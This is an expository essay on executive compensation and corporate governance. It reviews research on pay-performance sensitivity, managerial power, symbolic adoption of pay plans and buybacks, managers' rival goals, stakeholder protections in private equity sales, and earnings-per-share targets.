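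In 2009 Edmans, Gabaix and Landier, in *A Multiplicative Model of Optimal CEO Incentives in Market Equilibrium*, argued that Jensen and Murphy's low figure could be consistent with sensible contracts. In their model an executive's decisions change the company's value by a percentage, and slacking is worth more to her the richer she is. Here is a simplified version. Suppose slacking would cost the company a fraction ℓ of its value and is worth a fraction b of her annual pay w. If she holds K dollars of stock, slacking costs her ℓK, so she will work hard if

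ℓK ≥ bw, or K/w ≥ b/ℓ.

The size of the company does not appear in this condition. If slacking costs 5 percent of the company's value and is worth 30 percent of her pay, she needs stock worth six years' pay, whether the company is large or small. But executives' pay rises much more slowly than company size, so the same incentive means a smaller fraction of a larger company. These invented figures show the effect:

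| | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $5bn | $40bn |
| Chief executive's annual pay | $5m | $10m |
| Her stock | $30m | $60m |
| Sensitivity per $1,000 | $6.00 | $1.50 |
| Her loss if the company's value falls 10% | $3m | $6m |
| That loss as a share of her pay | 60% | 60% |
| Her loss on a project that destroys $10m | $60,000 | $15,000 |

By Jensen and Murphy's measure, the executive of the larger company has a quarter of the other's incentive, but by the percentage measure the two have equal incentives. The right measure depends on what the executive is tempted to do. A bad strategy can cost a large company billions, so its chief executive has a strong reason to avoid one. An unnecessary corporate jet costs about the same at either company, and neither executive's stock gives her much reason to refuse it. In *A Calibratable Model of Optimal CEO Incentives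 in Market Equilibrium*, an earlier version of their paper, Edmans, Gabaix and Landier (2007) concluded that incentive pay works for large problems such as the choice of strategy, and that boards should control perks by monitoring executives.

Whether executives' incentives have grown stronger also depends on the measure. From 1993 to 2006, they grew in dollars but hardly changed as percentages of executives' wealth. Strong incentives, by either measure, don't help when an executive is mistaken. Heaton thinks managers fail to maximise value more because they are optimistic about their companies than because they are disloyal. If an executive wrongly believes that an acquisition will pay off, owning a lot of stock may make her even more eager to go ahead with it.

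### Who designs the pay?

These calculations assume that the board acts for shareholders. Economists who make this assumption study efficient contracts, which pay executives enough to stay and give them the incentives that best serve shareholders, allowing for risk. Bebchuk and Fried, two law professors, rejected the assumption in their book *Pay without Performance* (2004). They argued that directors don't bargain very hard because they depend on the chief executive for their seats, their information and a pleasant working life. In their view, fear of outrage among investors and the press is mostly what limits pay, so boards prefer kinds of pay that attract little notice, such as generous pensions and share-based pay that rises even when the executive has not performed especially well.

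Ordinary stock options are a good test of this account. Suppose the stock market rises 20 percent while one company's shares rise from $100 to $110. The company has done worse than the market, but an executive with options to buy at $100 still gains $10 a share. Boards could have tied the purchase price to the market or to competitors' share prices, but very few did. Their choice is odd under the simplest theory of efficient contracts, because rewarding luck exposes an executive to risk without giving her any more reason to work.

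In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan measured how pay responded to luck, meaning changes in a company's performance that its executives couldn't control. For oil companies, they estimated how much of each company's performance came from changes in the world price of crude, and then how pay responded to that part alone. They did the same with exchange rates for companies facing foreign competition, and with the average performance of each industry. Pay responded about as strongly to luck as to performance in general. Companies with a large shareholder on the board rewarded luck less, as Bebchuk and Fried's account would predict.

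Defenders of efficient contracts argue that a boom raises the demand for talented executives, so a company must pay more to keep its own. Himmelberg and Hubbard made this argument in *Incentive Pay and the Market for CEOS* (2000), noting that other academics had turned to political explanations because pay moved with the market. Demand for talent could explain high pay after a lucky year, but it less easily explains the effect of a large shareholder on the board, since competitors will bid for a good executive whoever sits there. If it were the whole explanation, pay should also fall as readily after bad luck as it rises after good luck. Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn found in 2006 that pay did not, though later researchers disputed their result.

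The growth of chief executives' pay doesn't settle whether they had power over the boards that set it, either. Between 1982 and 1994 their median pay rose by 120 percent after inflation, while average workers' pay rose by about 7 percent. But the NBER summary notes that professional athletes' pay rose even more, and athletes aren't thought to control the people who hire them. Executive pay also rose while boards were adding more outsiders, which is some evidence against the managerial power account, though many of those outsiders had ties to the company.

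High executive pay did not reliably bring good returns for shareholders. According to *Performance for pay?*, companies in the top tenth for chief executive pay, adjusted for industry and size, earned abnormal returns of about −9 percent over the next three years. The pattern was stronger where executives received more incentive pay than their peers. This is only a correlation, so it does not show that high pay caused the poor returns.

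Murphy offers a third explanation, that boards made mistakes which Congress encouraged. He and Jensen had naively expected companies to replace salaries and bonuses with stock and options. Instead, companies added options to packages that were already competitive, and average inflation-adjusted executive pay at large companies tripled in under a decade. A 1993 law limited the tax deduction for executive salaries to $1 million but exempted performance pay. Directors also treated options as nearly free because they required no cash and no charge against profits, even though options cost shareholders more than they were worth to the executives who received them.

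Murphy also came to doubt the assumption, which he and Jensen had made, that the share price reflected the long-run effects of what executives do. Executives may know things that the market does not, such as that the stock is overvalued or that profits beat the forecast only because of accounting choices. In 2004 Jensen, Murphy and Wruck argued that managers who use such choices to beat analysts' forecasts destroy value, so a pay scheme meant to reduce agency costs can add to them.

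Recent evidence has not settled which account of executive pay is right. In January 2024 a Delaware judge, Kathaleen McCormick, cancelled the options that Tesla had granted Musk in 2018, by then worth about $56 billion. Musk owned about 22 percent of Tesla when the board approved them, so he already stood to gain about $220 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained, nearly 70 times Jensen and Murphy's figure. McCormick found that he had controlled the negotiations and that the board had not seriously asked whether he needed more incentive. Her findings closely fit Bebchuk and Fried's account. But Tesla had met the plan's very ambitious targets, and its shareholders approved the plan before and after the ruling. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the options, because cancelling them had left Musk unpaid for six years' work.

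Most boards face a much less powerful chief executive, and they also worry about what others will think. For *CEO Compensation: Evidence from the Field* (2023), Alex Edmans, Tom Gosling and Dirk Jenter surveyed directors and investors in Britain. About two-thirds of the directors said they would sacrifice some shareholder value to avoid a controversy over pay, which resembles the political pressure that Jensen and Murphy suspected in 1990. Directors also thought that a chief executive's drive and reputation motivated her more than incentive pay did. If they are right, a pay sensitivity of $3.25 or $22.75 is a poor guide to how hard she works for the shareholders.

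## Did firms adopt the reforms in practice or only on paper?

In the 1980s, many large American companies announced new pay plans but awarded nothing under them, and some also announced that they would buy back their own shares but bought few or none. Sociologists call this decoupling, formally adopting a policy while leaving practice largely unchanged. In one large sample, about half the plans of a widely recommended type never paid out. The evidence on buybacks is harder to interpret, because a company may have good reasons not to buy.

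### Policies for outsiders

*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) traces the idea of decoupling to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who studied schools in the 1970s. Schools adopted standards and procedures that seemed to meet the demands of government and the local community, but teachers went on teaching much as before. Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that an organisation needs outsiders' approval but also wants to protect its working routines from them, so it adopts a formal policy to win approval and keeps that policy separate from daily work. Later researchers described a small college whose affirmative action officer issued policies that satisfied the law but kept discretion over hiring and promotion.

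Case studies like these can show that decoupling happens, but not how often or in which organisations. The reforms that investors demanded of companies were easier to count. A company that adopted a pay plan had to describe it to shareholders and report what it awarded, so a researcher could compare the two.

### Pay plans without pay

A long-term incentive plan promises executives shares or cash if the company meets set targets, usually for profit, over three to six years. Its supporters thought it better than stock options, which can pay off just because the whole market rises. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) followed 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades and found that many adopted such plans but made little or no use of them. This was especially common where the chief executive was powerful or the company had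 been doing badly. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans, and Westphal and Zajac suggest that later adopters may have wanted mainly to look respectable to investors.

In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) then asked whether companies gained anything from an unused plan. The 408 large companies in their sample adopted 197 plans between 1985 and 1991, and made no awards under 102 of them, or 52 percent. (Their 2001 article gives the figure as 54 percent.) Delay doesn't explain the unused plans, because every company that made awards during the period had done so when it adopted the plan. The awards averaged 26 percent of total compensation, but some were as low as 2 percent, so some of the plans that companies did use were also close to token.

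To measure investors' reactions, Westphal and Zajac compared each company's share return with the return they would have expected from the market. They looked at the two days ending when the company mailed shareholders its proxy statement, the document that describes the plan. About half of these statements justified the plan in the language of agency theory, saying that it would bring executives' interests closer to shareholders'. The average excess returns were:

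| | Company made awards | Company made no awards |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| Plans with an agency-theory explanation | 2.15% | 2.83% |
| Plans without one | 1.44% | 1.37% |

Investors reacted at least as well to plans that firms did not use as to plans they did use, and the explanation affected their reaction more than the awards did. For a company worth $5 billion, the difference between an unused plan with the explanation and one without it comes to $73 million.

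It is less clear that investors were fooled. Companies announced a plan and its first awards in the same document, so a careful reader could have noticed when the awards were missing. Westphal and Zajac reply that investors at the time had no reason to know that a plan that started without awards would never have any. They also point out that an investor who suspects a plan is empty may still buy the shares if she expects other investors to welcome it.

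The explanation may also have accompanied other good news, since companies chose what to write and a proxy statement covers much more than one pay plan. The evidence that the gains lasted is weaker than the evidence for the two-day result. Over a period ending about a year after the mailing, the reported average is 1.99 percent for all plans, but 1.59 percent for plans with awards and 1.96 percent for plans without. These figures can't all be right, because the average for two groups combined can't be higher than both of their separate averages.

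Chief executives may have gained more from unused plans than shareholders did. Investors at the time also wanted companies to stop letting one person serve as both chief executive and board chair. In Westphal and Zajac's estimates, adopting a plan without making any awards cut the odds of separating the two jobs by 56 percent over the next three years. A company with a 5 percent chance of separating them in a given year would have just over a 2 percent chance after adopting such a plan. Plans with awards had a somewhat larger effect. The estimates account for how much control the board already had, but some other feature of these companies might still explain why they both adopted plans and kept the two jobs combined.

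### Did companies buy the shares they said they would?

Buybacks, in which a company pays cash for its own shares, were a natural remedy for the problem of spare cash that Jensen had described. The board authorises the company to buy a certain number of shares but usually sets no date, and the company may buy fewer or none.

Westphal and Zajac studied buybacks at 412 large companies, which adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In an average year after adoption, a company bought 9 percent of the shares available under its plan. Westphal and Zajac tracked each plan for five years, so companies bought at most about 45 percent of the shares on average, compared with about 43 percent under their earlier plans.

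Westphal and Zajac expected companies with powerful chief executives to buy back less stock, because buybacks use up cash the chief executives could otherwise spend as they liked. They rated a chief executive as more powerful if she had served longer than most directors, had been in office when most of them joined, also chaired the board, and faced directors who owned little stock. Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back slightly less. When the chief executive scored one standard deviation above the average on this index, the company bought back about 8.6 percent of the available shares a year instead of 9. The chief executive's own shareholding made no detectable difference.

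Directors who sat on several boards may have spread the practice of announcing buybacks and not carrying them out. Companies that shared directors with firms that had bought none of the shares they announced bought about 2 percentage points less a year than companies that shared directors with firms that had bought all of theirs. But similar companies tend to share directors, so the similarity might explain this result. Companies that had left an incentive plan unused also bought slightly less. Westphal and Zajac think executives learned from experience that they could announce a reform without carrying it out.

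Stephens and Weisbach (1998), in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs*, found that companies followed through on buybacks much more than Westphal and Zajac had found. In 450 programmes announced from 1981 to 1990, companies bought back an average of 74 to 82 percent of the announced shares within three years. The length of the follow-up can't explain the difference, because Westphal and Zajac tracked companies for two years longer and still found fewer purchases.

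The results may differ partly because the researchers measured purchases differently. Before 2004, American companies didn't have to report their share purchases each quarter, so researchers had to estimate them. Stephens and Weisbach used share counts and company accounts, which can include shares bought for other purposes. Westphal and Zajac used a commercial database and checked it against press reports, so they may have missed purchases nobody reported. Their companies were also among the largest in the country, and the larger companies in the sample bought a smaller fraction of the shares. Many of their plans probably date from the days after the stock market crash of October 1987, when companies wanted to reassure investors. Prices later recovered, and Stephens and Weisbach found that companies buy less after their shares have done well.

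The average can also be high when many companies buy nothing, because some companies buy far more than they announced. If four companies in ten bought nothing and the other six bought 130 percent of their target, the average would be 78 percent, which is in the middle of Stephens and Weisbach's range.

The two studies also had different results on cash flow. Stephens and Weisbach found that companies with more cash flow bought back more of their shares, which is consistent with companies buying when they can afford to. Westphal and Zajac found that companies with more cash flow per share bought back slightly less, which fits Jensen's view that managers hold on to spare cash. The studies measured cash flow and purchases differently, so neither result rules out the other.

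### When not buying serves shareholders

A company that announces a buyback and buys nothing may still have served its shareholders. Suppose its shares are worth $50 each but sell for $40. If it buys a million of them, the remaining shareholders gain $10 million at the expense of those who sold. But if the announcement makes other investors look more closely and they bid the price up to $50, buying no longer benefits the remaining shareholders. *The Share Repurchase Announcement Puzzle* (Bhattacharya and Jacobsen, 2016) builds a model on this idea. In the model, badly underpriced companies can correct their share price just by announcing a buyback, while slightly underpriced ones attract no attention and have to buy shares.

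According to a CFA Institute research summary (2016), 24 percent of companies that announced a buyback bought nothing in that fiscal year, and 13 percent bought nothing within four fiscal years. The companies that didn't buy were more undervalued than those that did. Their shares also rose more around the announcement, according to *Why Do Some Firms Announce Stock Buybacks But Not Follow Through?* (2015), published by Jacobsen's university, SMU. If investors were simply rewarding promises they expected companies to keep, shares should have risen more at the companies that followed through. But Westphal and Zajac could reply that investors often can't tell which promises are empty.

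An unfinished buyback is weaker evidence than an unused pay plan that a firm adopted a reform only on paper. A rise in the share price after a firm announces a buyback can remove its reason to buy the shares, but it gives executives no incentive under a pay plan that has awarded them nothing.

Disclosure rules may also have made companies more likely to carry out the buybacks they announced. From January 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, required companies to disclose their buybacks every quarter. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, followed 365 programmes announced that year and found that companies were more likely to complete them than before, and did so sooner. Profits were also growing in 2004, so companies may simply have had more money to spend. But if disclosure did make the difference,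 companies had previously bought back less than they announced partly because outsiders couldn't easily see the shortfall.

### The reforms that companies did carry out

Companies widely put other parts of the shareholder programme into practice. Dobbin and Jung (2010) argue in *The misapplication of Mr. Michael Jensen* that companies adopted the parts that encouraged risk and left out those that would have restrained it. Companies granted stock options, borrowed more, narrowed their lines of business and appointed outside directors. They did not make executives hold large amounts of stock for the long term, and their boards did not become independent, since many of the outside directors had ties to the company.

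Options and shares create different incentives because an option holder shares in gains but not in losses. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and its chief executive can take a gamble that will leave them at either $140 or $50, with equal chances. An executive who owns shares should refuse, because she would lose an average of $5 on each. An executive with options to buy at $100 has a reason to accept, because she gains $40 a share if the gamble succeeds and, if it fails, loses only the chance that the options would have become valuable anyway. A company can therefore tie pay to its share price, as the reformers asked, and still reward decisions that on average make its shareholders poorer.

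Executives' interests explain part of this pattern. Stock options made them rich, while a requirement to keep a large shareholding would have exposed them to losses, and an independent board could dismiss them. Few managers wanted heavy debt or a smaller company, but they accepted them, mainly under pressure from raiders and investors. The break-up of the conglomerates was one of the campaign's most lasting results.

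Investors also pushed harder for some reforms than for others. Jung and Dobbin report that more independent boards raised profits, but that fund managers marked down the shares of companies that made their boards more independent. An independent board might dismiss the chief executive or change strategy, which could lower the share price for a while and reduce the fund managers' annual bonuses.

Dobbin and Jung also trace both recessions of the 2000s directly to this one-sided adoption, which is much harder to accept. If executives took excessive risks because they owned too little stock, banks whose chief executives owned more should have done better in the financial crisis. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz looked for this effect in 2011 and didn't find it. Many bank chief executives held a great deal of their own bank's stock and lost heavily on it. Dobbin and Jung's account of which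 reforms companies chose can still be right even if those choices did not cause the recessions.

### Germany, and the promise to stakeholders

In their 2001 article, Westphal and Zajac suggested that decoupling might increase as the shareholder goal spread to countries where people resisted it. Germany was a good place to test this because employees there hold up to half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards, and many people regarded shareholder value as a foreign idea. Peer Fiss and Zajac's 2004 study of more than a hundred of the largest listed German companies during the 1990s found that some professed the goal to investors without adopting the practices that went with it, such as share-based pay. This was less common where powerful owners or executives were committed to the goal. The language of shareholder value was an easy way for German managers to please foreign investors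 without starting a fight with their workforce.

The opposite case came in August 2019, when 181 American chief executives signed the Business Roundtable's statement committing themselves to all their stakeholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita contacted the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the chief executive had and one said the board had. Boards normally approve major changes in a company's direction, so Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that most signatories didn't expect the statement to change much.

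They later examined the signatories' governance documents. Most companies that revised their guidelines over the next two years added nothing to improve the position of stakeholders, and most of the guidelines still put shareholders first. The companies also kept paying their directors largely in stock. When shareholders filed proposals about implementing the statement, companies commonly replied that signing it had not required them to change anything.

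The signatories could reply that they had nothing to change, since Jamie Dimon had said in 2019 that the new statement described how companies already operated. Documents are also an imperfect guide to practice. The incentive plans of the 1980s show that a company can adopt a policy without acting on it, and a company could treat its workers better without rewriting its guidelines.

In *The Systemic Symbolic Management of Corporate Purpose and Social Responsibility*, a recorded talk about his research, Westphal says that social and environmental targets have only a token place in most American executives' pay. Many boards have set up sustainability committees, but directors told his team that they don't normally expect the full board to consider the committee's work when it decides on strategy. If boards discuss social effects at all, they tend to do so after the decision, when they are preparing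 to explain it to the public. Westphal used to work for one of the consulting firms he criticises for helping companies design such token plans, so he has first-hand knowledge of the business, though the talk gives few figures.

Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that the signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often than other companies in the same industries. This counts against Dimon's claim that they were already serving everyone, although very large companies may be caught more often because they have more sites for inspectors to visit.

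Bebchuk and Tallarita also looked at more than a hundred large company sales agreed during the Covid-19 pandemic, when workers had good reason to fear for their jobs. Executives negotiated high prices for shareholders and often large payments for themselves, but rarely secured any protection for employees. The sales included companies that had not signed the statement, and in many of them Delaware law required the board to get shareholders the best price. The law still allowed boards to ask buyers for commitments to employees, but few seem to have tried.

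## What other goals did firms go on pursuing?

A manager who announces a reform but doesn't use it is presumably protecting something, such as her own freedom, her staff or an easier life. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, which Richard Cyert and James March published in 1963, before the shareholder campaign, explains how a company can pursue several such goals at once. Cyert and March, who were colleagues of Herbert Simon, described a large company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who bargain over what it should do. They thought companies typically have goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Each goal is a target level, as in Simon's satisficing, and nobody specifies how much of one the company would give up for another.

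### Three targets and no ranking

A hypothetical company makes washing machines. Its sales department wants to sell at least 1,000 machines a month. The warehouse staff want at least 300 in stock so that they can fill orders quickly, and the finance department wants a monthly profit of at least $100,000. The company deals with one missed target at a time, using the most obvious remedy.

| Month | What the company does | Machines sold | Stock at month's end | Profit |
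|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charges its usual $500 | 900 | 350 | $120,000 |
| 2 | Cuts the price to $480 | 1,000 | 250 | $115,000 |
| 3 | Adds overtime to rebuild stock | 1,000 | 350 | $90,000 |
| 4 | Ends overtime, restores the $500 price | 900 | 350 | $120,000 |

Sales are too low in the first month, so the company cuts its price. The extra sales deplete its inventory, so the company pays for overtime, which pushes profit below the target. It then drops the overtime and the price cut, and by the fourth month it is back where it started.

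If the company's choices reveal its preferences, it prefers month 2's results to month 1's, month 3's to month 2's, and month 1's to month 3's. No single score could produce these circular preferences. Yet the company makes a profit every month and answers each department's complaint fairly soon.

The company might also settle on one price. Cyert and March used the term organizational slack for the resources a company has beyond what it needs to keep everyone in the coalition. If there is enough slack for the finance department to accept $85,000, month 3 meets every target, so the company has no reason to change anything. Departments also adjust their targets with experience. After a few poor months, the sales department might decide that 900 machines was realistic, and the company would then stay at $500. It could end up at either price, depending on which department lowered its target first,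 without anyone having compared the two.

Cyert and March's examples of slack included paying workers more than they required, charging lower prices than necessary, and paying larger dividends than were needed to keep shareholders content. So they saw shareholders as one more group to satisfy, whereas Jensen wanted managers to maximise the value of the whole company.

A competent chief executive would probably notice the circle in this example and work out the best price. The circle is harder to notice in a company with dozens of departments, where problems arrive months apart and each department knows things the others don't. Half a century later, researchers had tested this part of the theory only narrowly. In a dissertation on the car industry, *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, Hu (2012) noted that earlier studies of how firms divide their attention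 had covered at most two goals.

### Managers who want a bigger company

Other economists thought managers had one main goal of their own, growth. William Baumol proposed in 1959 that they try to sell as much as possible while earning enough profit to keep shareholders satisfied. In the earlier pricing example, a manager who had to earn $40 million and otherwise wanted as much of the market as possible would charge $7, even though charging $9 would earn $20 million more.

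In a 1986 paper, Jensen traced the money for such growth to free cash flow, which he defined as the cash a company has left after paying for every project that is worth more than it costs. Suppose a company takes in $500 million and has good uses for $200 million. If the managers spend the other $300 million on a business that returns 5 percent, it will bring in $15 million a year. Shareholders who can earn 10 percent elsewhere at the same risk would need to invest only $150 million to get that income, so the managers have destroyed half the money's value. Managers still gain from this empire building, as economists call it, because running a larger company usually brings them more power, higher pay and more posts into which they can promote people.

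Takeovers provide some evidence of empire building. In a 1989 study, Wilbur Lewellen, Claudio Loderer and Ahron Rosenfeld found that share prices reacted worst to a company's acquisitions when its managers owned little of its stock. But one would expect to find empire builders at companies that make acquisitions, so this doesn't show what most managers want.

### What managers did when takeovers became harder

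Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, looked at what ordinary managers did when they had less to fear from raiders. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed business combination laws. These laws stop a raider who buys a large stake without the board's prior approval from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years. Raiders often planned to repay their loans by selling those assets, so the laws made hostile bids harder to finance.

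Each law covered companies with their legal home in the state, wherever their factories were. After Delaware passed its law in 1988, Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one belonging to a Delaware company and the other to a California company. A local boom could raise wages at both, but only the first had a newly protected parent company. If wages rose by 5 percent at the first and 4 percent at the second, the estimated effect of the law would be 1 percentage point. They applied this method to about 224,000 yearly records of American factories from 1976 to 1995.

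After a law, production workers' wages rose by 1.3 percent. White-collar wages, measured in separate data on head offices and similar sites, rose by about 4 percent. Factory closures and openings both fell. A company with 100 factories would normally have shut or sold nine a year and built or bought six or seven. Under a law, it would have shut or sold six or seven and built or bought between four and five. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so companies did not noticeably change in size.

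Once these managers felt safe from takeover, they opened fewer factories, whereas empire builders would have opened more. The only sign of empire building was in the offices, where staff grew by roughly a tenth. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager wants a quiet life. Closing a factory may mean facing a union and dismissing people she knows, and opening one means finding a good project and perhaps upsetting colleagues. Paying higher wages may also help her avoid conflict with workers.

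The protected factories became less productive compared with others in their industries, which suggests that higher wages didn't benefit shareholders by making workers more committed. The decline was largest from the second year onward, so a brief disruption doesn't explain it. Return on capital fell by about 0.8 percentage points from an average of 21 percent, but that estimate is fragile. It shrinks to 0.2 points once the calculation allows large and small factories to have different good and bad years.

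The laws now look like a worse natural experiment than they did in 2003. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, point out that 38 states had strong anti-takeover laws until the Supreme Court in effect struck them down in June 1982, so many companies were very well protected for several years of the "before" period. States also passed other kinds of takeover law in the 1980s, and many companies had their own defences, such as poison pills. Some companies had lobbied for the law that protected them, and Greyhound's executives practically wrote Arizona's.

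Karpoff and Wittry re-examined nine outcomes that researchers had linked to these laws, including profitability and capital spending but not wages or factory closures. When they allowed for such complications, the apparent effect of business combination laws disappeared for several outcomes, and for others it came mainly from the companies that had lobbied.

Bertrand and Mullainathan partly address the point about the early laws. When they used only data from 1987 to 1995, wages still rose by 0.7 percent, closures fell by 1.7 points and openings fell by 1.4. But this check doesn't account for the poison pills or the lobbying. If a company could already block a raider, it is unclear why a new law would have changed how its managers behaved. So the quiet-life result is a reasonable guess about the average manager but not a secure measurement.

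### Whose company is it?

Managers outside America and Britain were more willing to say that they served people other than shareholders. *Whose company is it?* (Yoshimori, 1995) compared Japan, the United States, Britain, Germany and France by asking whose interests a firm should serve. According to *What is a Business Corporation?* (Iwai, 2025), the American and British managers in Yoshimori's 1991 survey believed that a company belongs solely to its shareholders, while the Japanese, German and French managers took a broader view. A newspaper poll in 1981 had asked the presidents of 100 major Japanese companies a similar question. *Comparison of the Concept of Corporation between U. S. A. and Japan* reports that 64 percent answered that the company belonged to managers, employees and stockholders together, and only 18 percent that it belonged to stockholders.

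Such answers are evidence of what managers consider respectable to say. In Japan the answers matched what companies did, since large employers avoided layoffs and companies held each other's shares for the long term. Managers in the United States professed shareholder primacy, which fits less well with Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that managers there raised wages once they were safer from takeover.

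Outsiders can also change what a company does without changing what its managers want. When American state courts began to limit employers' freedom to dismiss workers, even managers who opposed the rulings would have changed their hiring. *Do Employment Protections Reduce Productivity?* (Autor, Kerr and Kugler, 2007) compared states before and after the rulings and found that fewer workers joined and left firms, and that productivity fell on one broad measure.

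Campaigners had a similar effect on TXU, a Texas electricity company that planned to build eleven coal-fired generating units. When private equity firms agreed to buy it in 2007, they wanted support from politicians and environmental groups, so they promised to drop eight of the eleven. The promise made the purchase easier to complete, so the buyers had a reason to make it even if they didn't care about the climate.

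### Selling the company

A sale for cash is a good test of how much executives care about stakeholders. Shareholders who are bought out for cash, as at Revlon, gain nothing from stakeholders' later goodwill towards the firm, and many of the executives leave too. Executives who still bargain for the staff are probably doing it for the staff's sake.

In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021) read the documents for 110 sales to private equity buyers between 2000 and 2019. All the companies were incorporated in states with constituency statutes, which let directors consider stakeholders. Workers had reason to worry about these sales, because one large study they cite found that employment at listed companies fell by 13 percent, relative to similar firms, in the two years after a private equity purchase.

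The sellers were not passive. Half the negotiations lasted more than 172 days, and in 78 percent of the sales the company obtained better terms than the buyer had first offered. These were the results:

| Group | What it obtained |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | A median premium of 25% over the earlier share price |
| Executives | A median of $13 million per team for their shares and $8 million in other payments |
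| Employees | Limits on layoffs in at most five of the 110 sales |
| Local communities | A pledge to keep the headquarters in place in 8% of sales |
| Customers | One promise, about privacy |
| Suppliers, creditors, the environment | Nothing |

In about two-thirds of the agreements, the buyer promised to maintain the pay and benefits of the employees it kept, usually for a year. But the buyer was free to dismiss them, and 94 percent of all the agreements barred employees and other outsiders from enforcing any promise made for their benefit.

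Executives did little for stakeholders even in sales where they had little reason to fear that shareholders would reject a lower price. Suppose a company is worth $400 million on the stock market, a buyer offers $500 million, and a year without layoffs would cost the buyer $20 million. If the price fell by the full $20 million, shareholders would still receive a premium of 20 percent, and most would probably accept. Bebchuk and colleagues picked out 30 sales with a premium above 25 percent in which the owners of more than 70 percent of the shares had voted in favour, so the executives had room to bargain for something else. Almost none of the 30 sales protected any stakeholder. The one clear exception for workers was a promise to retain 25 named employees.

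Fear of the courts doesn't explain the pattern either. In 58 of the sales, the state's courts had expressly rejected the *Revlon* rule, which requires a board selling the company to get shareholders the best price. Stakeholders did about as badly in those sales as in the rest. They also did badly in the 16 sales from 2017 to 2019, when executives talked a great deal about stakeholders.

Bebchuk and colleagues think executives' incentives explain this, because a higher price made the executives richer and protection for the staff did not. The evidence supports them, with some limits. A board that cared a great deal about its workers might have refused to sell to private equity, and would then be missing from the sample. Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledged on ProMarket, a website about economics and business, that many stakeholders also have contracts that may protect them after a sale. They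 also count the TXU sale as having no protection for the environment, presumably because the buyers made their promise to campaigners outside the sale agreement.

The sales make the higher wages in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study look less generous. A manager who must work with her employees next year has a selfish reason to keep them happy, and she loses that reason when she sells the company and leaves. If managers cared about workers for their own sake, more of them should have asked the buyers for something on the workers' behalf.

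### Did kindness to workers show a second goal?

A defender of shareholder value can explain nearly any decent treatment of workers or customers as a way to make money in the long run. Suppose a company pays its workers $1 million a year more than it has to, and saves $1.2 million on recruiting and training as a result. A company that cares only about its own value would pay the extra wages, and so would one that also cares about its workers. We therefore can't infer a company's goal from the extra wages.

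The two companies act differently if the saving shrinks. If another local employer closes, for example, new workers become easy to find, and the extra wages might save only $700,000. The company that cares only about value should then cut the extra wages. The other will keep paying them if it thinks its workers' welfare is worth at least the remaining $300,000 a year. A company of the kind Cyert and March described may also keep paying them, because nobody examines the wages as long as it meets its profit target. We would have to see what happens after a bad year to tell these last two apart. The company with targets might cut wages as soon as it misses its profit target, even if the extra wages have started to save money again.

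A company might also keep wages high because its executives sincerely but mistakenly believe that this helps shareholders. The timing in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study helps test this explanation, because managers who believed this had a reason to pay high wages before the takeover laws as well as after. They might answer that raiders had forced them to neglect the long term, but then productivity should have recovered as the new policy began to work, and the study found no sign of this. If the laws did cause these changes, they are better evidence of a separate goal than high wages alone would be.

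Executives' statements about their motives are weaker evidence. The business judgment rule gives directors a strong reason to describe their decisions as good for the company in the long run, while those who want to impress employees or the press have reasons to claim motives other than profit. A statement is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests. Henry Ford and the controlling shareholders of craigslist, for example, admitted to aims other than profit and lost in court, though Ford may also have wanted to keep money from a rival.

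## What happened when managers and staff were paid on a measure?

People can also fail to serve a company's goal without having a rival goal, simply by doing whatever their pay depends on. A bank clerk can hardly affect the share price, and Jensen himself thought that lower levels of a company generally needed a different measure. Companies therefore track or reward other quantities, called proxy measures, in place of the goal.

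Suppose a bank wants loyal customers and pays its branch staff for each new account. One clerk ignores the goal and works as she always has. Another persuades customers to open accounts they have no use for. This raises the measure honestly but doesn't advance the goal, because the customers are no more loyal than before. A third falsifies the measure by opening accounts in customers' names without asking them. The unused pay plans of the 1980s let executives ignore the goal. Once companies attached real rewards to a measure, the other two problems became more likely.

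### From the share price to the sales quota

At the top of a company, the usual substitute for shareholder value is earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) give three reasons: investors want one simple figure they can compare across companies, the press reports this one, and investment banks can judge their analysts by how well they forecast it. Nearly two-thirds of the American financial executives they surveyed ranked earnings as the measure that mattered most to outsiders. Each quarter, executives wanted to beat both the average analyst forecast and the figure for the same quarter a year earlier.

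Earnings per share can rise without the company becoming more valuable. A company that earns $100 million and has 50 million shares earns $2.00 a share. If it spends $80 million of spare cash to buy back 2 million shares, giving up $2 million a year in interest, it earns $98 million on 48 million shares, or $2.04 a share. *Buybacks and the board* (Fields 2016), a report on interviews with 44 company directors, says that about 31 percent of annual bonus plans and 22 percent of long-term plans depended on earnings per share in 2016. Directors said their boards allowed for buybacks when setting the targets, but only 20 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed that they did so.

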